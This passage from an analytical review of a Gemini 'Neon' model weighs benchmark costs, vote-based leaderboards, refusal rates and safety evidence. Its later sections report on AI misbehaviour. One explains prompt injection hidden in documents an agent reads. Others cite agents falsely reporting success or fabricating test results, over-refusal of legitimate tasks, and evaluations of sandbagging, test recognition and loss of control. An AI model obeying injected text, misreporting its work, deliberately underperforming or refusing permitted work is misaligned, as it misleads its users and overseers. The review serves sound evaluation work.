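| Neon, high | $1.33 | $5.21 | $6.54 |
| Carbon, high, at the promotional price | $1.15 | $7.37 | $8.52 |
| Carbon, high, at the standard price | $2.29 | $6.23 | $8.52 |

Cursor most likely used Carbon's promotional price. It says it applies each model's published rates, and the price list in its *Models & Pricing* appears to have shown Carbon at $2/$10 on 27 November. Input estimates also support this. If a cached token counts as a twentieth of a new one, as in Google's prices, Neon and Hydrogen at xhigh each took in the equivalent of about 39,000 new tokens per step. The figure for Carbon at high would be 38,000 at the promotional price but only 16,000 at the standard price, far below the other Gemini 4 models.

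On this reading, Neon used less than half as much input as Carbon by the same measure, mainly because it finished in 56 steps instead of 97. This more than offset Neon's higher token prices, making it 23% cheaper.

Cursor's changelog on 1 December recorded price adjustments for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several GPT-5.6 models, but none for Carbon. At its current price, Carbon would cost $17.04 per task instead of $8.52. Neon at xhigh looks 25% more expensive than Carbon in Cursor's table, but would be 37% cheaper than Carbon at the current price. Neon at high would be 62% cheaper.

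The token counts also help check Google's speed claim. At the output speeds Artificial Analysis measured, Carbon at high would take about 33 minutes to generate its output and Neon about 13, so Neon would be two and a half times as fast. Neon's fewer steps should also reduce the time spent waiting for tools, so a threefold gain is plausible on this kind of work. At xhigh, Neon would take about 21 minutes to generate its output and be only 1.6 times as fast as Carbon at high.

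### A new version and a new owner

Just before Neon's release, Cursor modified some of the test's problems and gave agents more time. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) recorded version 4.0 on 16 November, and Google cited version 4.1 two days later. Carbon's score at the high setting rose from 60.4% to 61.5%, and Hydrogen's at the xhigh setting rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. Hydrogen's increase is larger than Neon's lead over Carbon at the high setting, so another revision could change the order.

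Cursor also has a stake in the results. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, bought the company in August and renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of November. Cursor and the AI division train Grok together. Cursor's subscriptions include Grok, while customers pay separately for Google's models. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, notes that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models.

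The results show little sign that the new owner has tilted the test toward its own products. The best Grok result, 48.6% for Grok 4.7, ranks 22nd, and Google's models hold the top four places. The harness may matter more, since LLMReference notes that Cursor credited part of Fable 5.2's score to improvements in the prompt and harness.

Cursor customers on team and enterprise plans will also pay more than the table shows, because Cursor adds $0.25 per million tokens for most outside models, including for cached tokens. Neon's cached input would then cost $0.40 per million tokens instead of $0.15. In Aleinikov's coding session, the surcharge would add about 23 cents to Neon's $1.14.

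### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes trick questions designed to catch models that rely on familiar patterns. It has 213 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, and each score is an average of five runs. Models don't need tools or long documents to answer the questions.

Copes (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, extracted these figures from SimpleBench's public data on 23 November:

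| Model | Score | Output tokens per question | Output price per million | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.9% | 537 | $40 | $5.15 |
| Neon | 94.4% | 2,385 | $15 | $7.99 |
| Carbon | 92.6% | 7,456 | $10 (promotional) | $16.21 |
| Argon | 91.7% | 520 | $10 (promotional) | $1.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 575 | $20 | $2.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 77.3% | 69 | $40 | $0.96 |

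Fable costs less than Neon here, even though its output price is 2.7 times as high, because Neon writes 4.4 times as many tokens. The output for one answer costs about 3.6 cents with Neon and 2.1 cents with Fable. Carbon and Argon share the lowest output price in the table, but Carbon's long reasoning makes it the most expensive model to run. At its standard price, Carbon's run would cost $32.42, four times as much as Neon's.

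The top models' scores are close, with Neon about four questions ahead of Carbon and about one behind Fable. Several models score above 90%, which leaves the test little room to separate them. On 16 November, SimpleBench's introduction still described humans as better than every model, citing an average of 83.7% for nine people. Neon's score is more than ten points above that average, though the best of the nine scored 95.4%.

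Copes's figures don't include the models' thinking levels, which could explain much of the difference in token use if, for example, Argon ran at a lower level than Carbon. Paying for more reasoning than a question needs can also bring little benefit. Argon scored only 2.7 points less than Neon for less than a sixth of the cost, or less than a third at Argon's current price.

SimpleBench shows how much a model writes to answer a short, self-contained question. This helps in estimating the cost of a chatbot, but it is little help for a coding job in which input makes up most of the cost.

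### Neon's saving at each Carbon price

To make the three tests comparable, the table gives Carbon's cost in each at both its standard and promotional prices. The conversion is based on the assumption that Zapier used the standard price and that Cursor and SimpleBench used the promotional one.

| Test | Neon's thinking level | Neon's cost at Carbon's promotional price | Neon's cost at Carbon's standard price |
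|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | high | 17% less | 58% less |
| CursorBench | high | 23% less | 62% less |
| AutomationBench | xhigh | 59% more | 20% less |
| CursorBench | xhigh | 25% more | 37% less |
| SimpleBench | Unstated | 51% less | 75% less |

During the promotion, Neon was cheaper than Carbon at high and more expensive at xhigh in the two tests that state a level, as in Artificial Analysis's index. The saving at high was smaller than the 32% Google advertised, but it has nearly doubled under the prices in force since 1 December.

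## User votes, blind comparisons and single trials

Some leaderboards rank models by user votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer before learning the models' names. Votes can capture qualities that an automatic check misses, such as whether a web page looks good or an explanation is easy to follow. With a model as fast as Neon, though, votes may well depend on the speed of the answer and not only its quality.

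### How votes become an Elo rating

The usual summary of such votes is an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

| Rating lead | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
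| 400 | 91% |

After each vote, points move from the losing model to the winning one, and an unexpected win moves more points. If an even match moves 10 points, a model rated 200 above its opponent gains about 5 by winning and loses about 15 by losing. Many leaderboards instead calculate all the ratings at once from the full set of votes, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings.

Only differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful, so Neon's rating on AA-Briefcase can't be compared with its rating on any other leaderboard. Small differences also take many votes to establish. With a 12-point gap, it would take about 3,200 head-to-head comparisons between the two models to bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of the lead.

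### Voting before the answers finish

The blogger micjm looked at how much speed affects these votes, according to O'Shei. The OpenRouter speeds mentioned earlier, 127 tokens per second for Neon and 46 for Carbon, come from micjm. Aleinikov also gives 127 for Neon, perhaps from the same source. Artificial Analysis measured a smaller difference. Speeds on a service like OpenRouter vary with demand, and Carbon was half price that week, which may have raised demand for it. If the OpenRouter speeds are typical of what developers get, Neon at xhigh would finish writing about 2.4 times as fast as Carbon, instead of 1.7 times.

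Micjm then modeled win rates on Agent Duel, a leaderboard with blind head-to-head votes. Generation speed influenced the votes nearly as much as the models' capability did, largely because people often vote before the answers finish.

Suppose two agents do equally good work, but 30% of voters choose before the slower one is done, and they all pick the faster one. The other 70% wait and split evenly. The faster agent then wins 65% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 108 Elo points despite no difference in quality. Even if the voters who waited preferred the slower agent's work by 60 to 40, the faster one would still win 58% of the votes and rank higher.

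After accounting for Neon's speed, micjm projected an Elo of 1,066 for it, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,078. The projection estimates how people would vote on Neon from their votes on other models, not from votes on Neon's own answers. At that rating, Neon would win 48% of its comparisons with Opus. But an error of up to 50 points in either direction could put the share anywhere from 41% to 55%, so the projection doesn't show which model voters would prefer.

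The finding about speed is plausible, but it's hard to know how far to trust the "nearly as much", because the relative weight of two influences depends on which models are in the data. If the models on Agent Duel differ enormously in speed and only slightly in capability, speed will look important there and might matter much less on another leaderboard. Fast models may also share another trait that voters like, such as shorter answers. The leaderboard's operator could test for this by delaying some answers at random. It could also compare votes cast before and after both answers were complete. If speed still swayed the people who waited, early voting couldn't be the whole explanation.

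Tokens per second is also an incomplete measure for this purpose, because voters wait through the thinking as well. At the OpenRouter speeds, an answer of each model's average length on SimpleBench would take Neon 19 seconds and Carbon 2 minutes 42 seconds. Neon would finish almost nine times as fast, although it generates tokens less than three times as fast. At xhigh, however, Neon takes nearly a minute to produce its first token, which could lose it votes against a model that starts writing immediately.

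O'Shei sensibly concludes that whether Neon matches Opus on complex reasoning depends on how well it completes tasks under strict checks. CursorBench and Artificial Analysis's coding agent index already provide some evidence of this kind for coding, and it favors Neon. O'Shei also writes that fast generation makes agents cheaper to run, but Google charges by the token, so speed alone saves time but not money.

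### Second place for steerability on Agent Arena

According to AiSeek, Google reported at Neon's launch that the model ranked second for steerability on the Agent Arena Index. Arena, the company behind the index, assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens while people use it for their own work, rather than asking them to vote between two answers. In one week, people gave these agents 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video.

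Steerability measures how well an agent responds when a user corrects it, for example with "you misread the file". The correction counts as a success if the user accepts the new attempt, and as a failure if the user rejects it or gives up. Arena compares each model's average with the average for a baseline mix of models. If users accepted 80% of one model's new attempts and 70% across the mix, the model's effect would be plus 10 points. Users are assigned models at random, so a model can't score well just because its users tend to bring easier work.

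That protection is weaker for steerability than for the other signals. Users correct a model only when something goes wrong, and a better model may fail mostly on the hardest requests. The corrections it receives would then be harder to carry out than those given to a model that fails on simple requests. Speed could also affect measured steerability, since an impatient user may give up on a slow fix.

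A rank without a score can also hide a small difference. In Arena's ranking of 69 models for coding agents, Claude Opus 5 is ninth with 1,246 points and Argon is fifteenth with 1,229, a gap of 17 points. Hydrogen is fourteenth with 1,235. Arena updated its method on 18 November, the day Google released Neon, so older descriptions of the signals may not match the index that Google cited.

Still, most tests in this area don't measure steerability. On AutomationBench, the agent gets one request and no further guidance. At work, people often look at a first attempt and ask for changes, and each extra round costs money. Arena calculates the actual cost of sessions and finds that some models with low token prices are expensive in practice because they take more steps or users need more turns. A model that fixes its mistakes the first time it is asked can therefore be cheaper than its cost per task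 on a one-request test suggests.

### Marie Haynes's blind test

Marie Haynes (2026), in *I Blind-Tested 3 Gemini Models On Real SEO Questions*, compared Neon with Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash on six questions about search engine optimization (SEO), the work of getting websites to appear higher in search results. Neon won five of the six. Haynes wanted to know whether the newest model is better or people just assume it is. A blind comparison is a good way to test this because the judge can't favor a model because of its name.

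If the three models were equally good, Neon would win at least five of six questions about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of its advantage is much less certain. A 95% confidence interval for its share of wins on questions like these runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

Marketing advice is also harder to judge than code. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but a website owner may wait months to learn whether a change improved the site's ranking, and even then something else could have caused the improvement. A reader can judge only how accurate and useful the advice seems, so the result reflects how convincing Neon's answers are more than whether they work.

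The test did not include Carbon, so it can't support Google's claim of near-Carbon performance. It does support Neon's place above Hydrogen in Google's range. Neon's token prices are twice Hydrogen's, but the difference in a real bill can be smaller. In the SimpleBench figures that Copes collected, a run cost $7.99 with Neon and $4.71 with Hydrogen. Neon cost 70% more rather than 100% more because it wrote fewer tokens per question. Someone who asks a few marketing questions a day would hardly notice the difference, but a company that generates advice for thousands of clients would want to know how often Hydrogen's answer is good enough.

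### Flavio Copes's small trials

Copes, who writes about programming, ran Neon against Opus 5.5 and Carbon on four jobs: two small coding tasks, rewriting a commit message (the note that describes a change to a project's code), and searching a 100,000-token prompt. Neon got all four right. That is encouraging, but four jobs are too few to show how reliable the model is, since one that failed half of all such jobs would still get four in a row right about 6% of the time.

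The costs are more informative, because they went in opposite directions:

| Job | Neon's cost | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search through 100,000 tokens | 42% less | Mostly input, where Neon's price is low |
| Short coding prompt | 3 times as much as Opus | Almost 8 times as many reasoning tokens |

The 42% saving was probably also against Opus. Reading 100,000 tokens with Neon costs at least $0.30 if none of them are cached, so the model it was compared with must have cost about $0.52. Carbon's input would have cost only $0.20 at its promotional price, so it would have needed more than 30,000 tokens of output to reach that total. Opus's input would have cost about $0.40. The price difference alone gives Neon a 25% saving over Opus, and the rest could come from shorter output or differences in how the two companies divide text into tokens.

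The short prompt asked for a CSV parser, a program that reads tables stored as plain text. Neon used eight times as many reasoning tokens as Opus at three quarters of the output price, so its reasoning cost six times as much. Its total cost was only three times as high because both models also had to read the request and write the program. If those steps took the same number of tokens for each model, reasoning made up about 43% of Opus's total cost and 86% of Neon's.

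SimpleBench and the coding tests show the same split between short questions and long tasks. A single short prompt costs very little. If Opus's answer cost 2 cents, Neon's would cost 6, and the difference would reach $40 after a thousand prompts. But for a service that handles mostly short requests, Copes's parser is a better guide than Artificial Analysis's average cost per task.

Copes recommends leaving Neon on high and says this is almost always better than xhigh. The AutomationBench and CursorBench results are consistent with this.

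### Theo's longer review

The developer Theo used Neon nonstop on real projects in T3 Code, an app for working with coding agents, and then posted a 32-minute review. In the examples Copes picks out, Neon debugged a slow VPS (a virtual server rented from a hosting company), set up another machine and handed over the work, diagnosed a bug in T3 Code itself, and made a project called TS-Rust smaller and faster. It also followed an instruction not to do something. The review included criticism of Neon too, which Copes discusses separately.

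Work like this is messier than most benchmark tasks. A server may be slow because of a fault in the program, the database, the settings or the hosting company's hardware, and the agent has no prepared test to confirm that it has found the right one. If the work moves to a second machine, the agent also has to pass on what it has learned and what remains to be done. A benchmark that gives each task a fresh environment and deletes it afterward does not test this handoff.

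Obeying the negative instruction also matters because an agent that fixes the right bug but changes a file it was told to leave alone creates new work for the developer. Theo's experience fits the AutomationBench results, where Neon seems to break fewer rules than Carbon, although one obeyed instruction is weak evidence that Neon usually obeys them.

Theo also knew which model was running, unlike voters in a blind test, and could rephrase a request or step in when Neon went off course. An experienced developer may do this without noticing, and a less experienced one may not get the same results. Copes concludes from this review, SimpleBench and a chart of costs by thinking level that Neon is "much stronger than a 'medium' model has any right to be".

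### Google's 12-hour Turing demonstration

*Neon单任务成本降32%，适合落地做哪类AI产品啊？* (选购思维课, 2026), an AI-generated article on Sina Finance, describes the longest single job, a 12-hour task from Google in Antigravity. Neon used archive photographs to rebuild the study where the mathematician Alan Turing worked in 1936, then built a working universal Turing machine inside the 3D scene.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed list of rules. A universal one can imitate any other, because it reads the other machine's rules from its own tape. Turing described it in 1936, and it became a foundation of computer science. This half of the demonstration is easy to check by giving the machine the rules for adding two numbers and seeing whether the right sum appears on the tape. The room is harder to judge, since photographs show only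 some of it and the model has to invent the rest.

Google ran the job with Antigravity's command for teams of agents, so the result shows what Neon can do as part of a team in Google's own harness. It is still evidence that the system kept a long project coherent for half a day at least once. Few of the published tests run nearly that long.

One success chosen for a launch can't show how often such projects succeed. If they worked only one time in ten, a company that tried ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The article also gives no cost for the demonstration, although it argues that Neon makes such long tasks more affordable. A single agent writing without a pause for 12 hours at 110 tokens per second would produce about 4.8 million tokens, which would cost $71 at Neon's output price. Input and the team's other agents would add to that. A customer planning similar work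 would need to multiply the whole bill by the number of attempts needed to get one good result.

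## Evidence on safety, honesty and misuse

Google published Neon's model card, a short document on a model's design, testing and limits, within about ten hours of announcing the model. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион токенов, первое место среди кодинг-агентов и $3 за миллион на входе*, linked to the card on the morning of 19 November and took Neon's context and output limits from it. Google acknowledges in its technical documentation that Neon can give wrong answers. The documentation lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so without a search tool Neon should have little or no information about later events.

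The card was missing from Google DeepMind's index, probably because Google had not updated it. The index also left out Carbon and Hydrogen, and its newest entry was dated 5 November.

Google does not seem to have published a separate safety report for Neon, though it published one for Argon in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Google also published a blog post about Argon's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on 13 October, the day Argon became generally available. The fullest public account of safety in the Gemini 4 family is therefore about Argon, which Neon has replaced in the Gemini app.

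### Protection against misuse and prompt injection

AiSeek reports that Google says Neon keeps Carbon's protections against severe misuse and prompt injection. Severe misuse includes getting help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Prompt injection targets a model's ordinary users. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it for a user may obey it. A company that uses Neon to check a thousand contracts a week is exposed to this because other people wrote the contracts.

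The claim is about which protections Neon has, but the same protections can work less well on a different model. For example, a hidden instruction might fail on one model and work on another with identical safeguards.

Google has reported one result for Neon itself, from a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Antipov writes that Neon resisted every attack. The test used Neon's highest thinking level and additional safeguards. Most customers will use the default level, high, and developers who call the model from other software may not have the same safeguards.

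If Neon resisted 100 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 0.3% if it resisted 1,000. Neither figure would apply to new kinds of attack, and Antipov rightly warns that the result doesn't prove complete protection.

### How refusals affect a test score

Neon refused 1.98% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and none on Terminal-Bench Science, according to AiSeek's summary of Google's announcement. Both benchmarks consist of legitimate technical and scientific work, so a refusal is normally a mistake. For example, a model might refuse a harmless security task because it looks like preparation for an attack.

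The 1.98% refusal rate probably doesn't come from the runs behind the Artificial Analysis index. Those runs include three attempts at each of 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, and the closest rate possible with 198 attempts is 2.02% (four refusals).

A refused task normally counts as a failure, so refusals lower a model's score:

Score = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate on the tasks it attempts

Neon scored 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a slightly newer version. If it refused 1.98% of tasks there too, it succeeded on about 66.5% of those it attempted, so refusals lowered its score by about 1.3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Neon by 0.6 points on that test, so Neon's refusals alone could explain its second place. But Opus may also have refused some tasks, in which case its score would understate its ability too.

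The lower score is the right one for a customer, since a refused job doesn't get done. But someone who got around the refusals would have the model's full ability, so the higher score is more relevant to judging how dangerous the model could be.

Neon refused no tasks on Terminal-Bench Science, which is good news for researchers because strict protections against biological misuse could easily have blocked ordinary laboratory work. But Google's two figures don't measure how often Neon refuses requests that it should refuse. Measuring that requires a separate set of harmful requests, because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect result on both figures.

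### Google's claims about honesty

Google says Neon has the lowest fabrication rate of any Gemini model in internal testing with Antigravity. The Chinese outlet Zhidx and AiSeek both report this without giving the rate or defining fabrication. In agent work, fabrication usually means making something up about the task, such as reporting that the test in the earlier date repair example passed without having run it.

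Neon's fabrication rate could be the lowest of any Gemini model and still be high. Google's claim would be true if the previous best model fabricated something in 20% of sessions and Neon did so in 19%. Zapier found that an earlier Gemini model reported success in 91% of its failed tasks, which suggests that Google had a lot of room for improvement. The claim also covers only Google's own harness, which may reduce fabrication by showing the model its test results after each change.

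Google reportedly also says Neon passed 99.2% of cases in an internal test of agent honesty. This figure is harder to trace, and AiSeek's detailed summary of the announcement doesn't include it. If it is accurate, the company with a thousand contracts each week might get about eight dishonest reports a week, although the real number could be much lower if Google chose test cases that tempt a model to lie.

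It is unclear what counts as a pass, how many cases Google used, which thinking level it chose and how Carbon performed. If Google used only 125 cases, a 99.2% score would mean one failure, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%.

### Hallucination rates

A different measure, the hallucination rate, comes from AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis index that lets a model admit it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, twice as many as the index now uses. Artificial Analysis (2025) describes the hallucination rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer:

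Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

The rate is therefore not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a rate of 11% in October and Argon 4%, both at high, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at max. Together with the models' accuracy or net scores, these rates show roughly what happens over 1,000 questions:

| Model and level | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | No correct or wrong answer | Share of correct and wrong answers that are correct |
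|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, high | 4% | 480 | 21 | 499 | 96% |
| Carbon, high | 11% | 580 | 46 | 374 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | 653 | 173 | 173 | 79% |

The figures for Opus follow from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus gives about 73 more correct answers than Carbon, but also about 127 more wrong ones. A lawyer who can't check every answer would probably prefer Carbon, while someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Opus.

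A model can have a low rate without knowing much, because one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

The public results don't include Neon's own rate. Artificial Analysis must have measured it to calculate Neon's index score, but the company's launch article doesn't give it. The article attributes Neon's small lead over Carbon to office work, visual reasoning and coding, and doesn't mention factual knowledge.

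The ranking in *All evaluations* includes Claude Fable 5.2, a November model. The three lowest rates belong to Carbon at medium, Argon and LFM3-1.7B. If Artificial Analysis had added Neon when the ranking was made, Neon's rate must be at least about 8% at every level in the ranking. If not, the ranking provides no evidence about Neon's rate.

Carbon's or Argon's rate is a poor substitute for Neon's. Argon and Carbon came out only weeks apart, but Carbon's rate at the high thinking level is almost three times Argon's. Carbon's rate also varies by thinking level, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. Longer reasoning may lead the model to give a plausible guess when it would otherwise have answered "I don't know." Neon has an additional level, xhigh, so a single rate might not describe it well.

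Revisions to the test can also change the rate. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15%. A month later, it was 4% on a revised version of the test. A future figure for Neon will be comparable with Carbon's 11% only if both come from the same version.

Some news reports confuse fabrication with hallucination. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a record-low "hallucination rate" for Neon, but the figure came from Google's internal test of fabrication in Antigravity. The two rates can differ widely, since a model might answer "I don't know" when asked the date of a treaty but still falsely report that it ran a software test.

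The outside results make Google's claim of steady progress more believable. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had measured, at 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times as high. By the following autumn, Google's models had the lowest rates of any leading models. Neon may well continue this trend, but it could also guess more often than Carbon, as Carbon guesses more often than Argon.

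### The version for cybersecurity

Google also made a version called Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, which looks for flaws in software, checks whether an attacker could exploit them and repairs the code. Attackers could use the same abilities, so Google gives access only to defenders it has vetted, through its Fairwind Program. The program is older than Neon, and Google's Argon report describes it under "Trusted Access".

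At Neon's launch, Google said these defenders would get the cyber version in the following days. Other customers can use the general model, with its usual protections.

Google reports that the cyber version scored 76% on the hard tier of AutoBaxBench, which tests whether a model writes secure code. Google's claim that Neon writes more secure code than Carbon on this test may also refer to the cyber version, so the general model may not do as well.

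Antipov lists three more results for the cyber version: 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, 51.26% on WebExploitBench v1.2 and 70.7% on CWE-bench v2, which tests the repair of common types of flaws. He warns that the model won't necessarily find or fix the same share of flaws in real systems. A benchmark task contains a known flaw and a way to check the answer, while a company's network may have thousands of programs and no list of their flaws. A repair that fixes one flaw can also break something else.

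### What carries over from the Argon report

Google's safety assessments rely on critical capability levels. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model that reaches one can still be safe to release, but its safety then depends on the safeguards rather than on its lack of ability.

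Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached its critical levels in biology and cybersecurity, which is a weaker claim than finding that it had. Tests can be inconclusive when a model does well on everything testers can safely measure but nobody knows how much it would help a real attacker. The cautious response is to apply the safeguards as if the model had reached the level.

Google probably can't rule this out for Neon, which scores about ten points higher than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index. That index doesn't test dangerous biology, and a model can improve at office work without becoming more useful to an attacker. But Neon also did much better than Argon on RiemannBench, which tests research-level mathematics, and Google considered Neon strong enough in cybersecurity to build a restricted version.

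The Argon report also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions in ways they can't easily stop. It has sections on outside testing for each of its three areas of misuse. Google looked at whether Argon could recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, which would make a dangerous model look safe. Google found that Argon did not significantly speed up the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with humans still involved.

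Some of this work applies to the whole family, but much of it depends on the model:

| Subject | Likely to apply to Neon | Needs a test of Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and cybersecurity | The critical levels and the ways an attacker might use a model | How much Neon could help an attacker, including at xhigh |
| Safeguards against misuse | Account rules and vetting for the Fairwind Program | How often Neon gives harmful help despite the safeguards |
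| Loss of control | The scenarios that Google considers dangerous | Whether Neon cheats, exceeds its instructions or underperforms on purpose |
| AI research | The method of assessment | How much faster researchers work with Neon |

Google has a reasonable case for reusing part of an assessment. It released four models in seven weeks, and repeating the full assessment for a model very similar to the last one would take experts away from more important questions. Google DeepMind already does something like this in its model cards. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on its limitations and acceptable use.

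The argument is strongest when a new model is no more capable than the one Google tested and people use it in the same way. Neon is more capable than Argon and has a higher thinking level. In Antigravity, it can also direct several Hydrogen agents at once, so a mistake or an overstepped instruction could spread to all of them. Google may have tested all of this before the release. If so, publishing the results would let outsiders judge how far the Argon report still applies.
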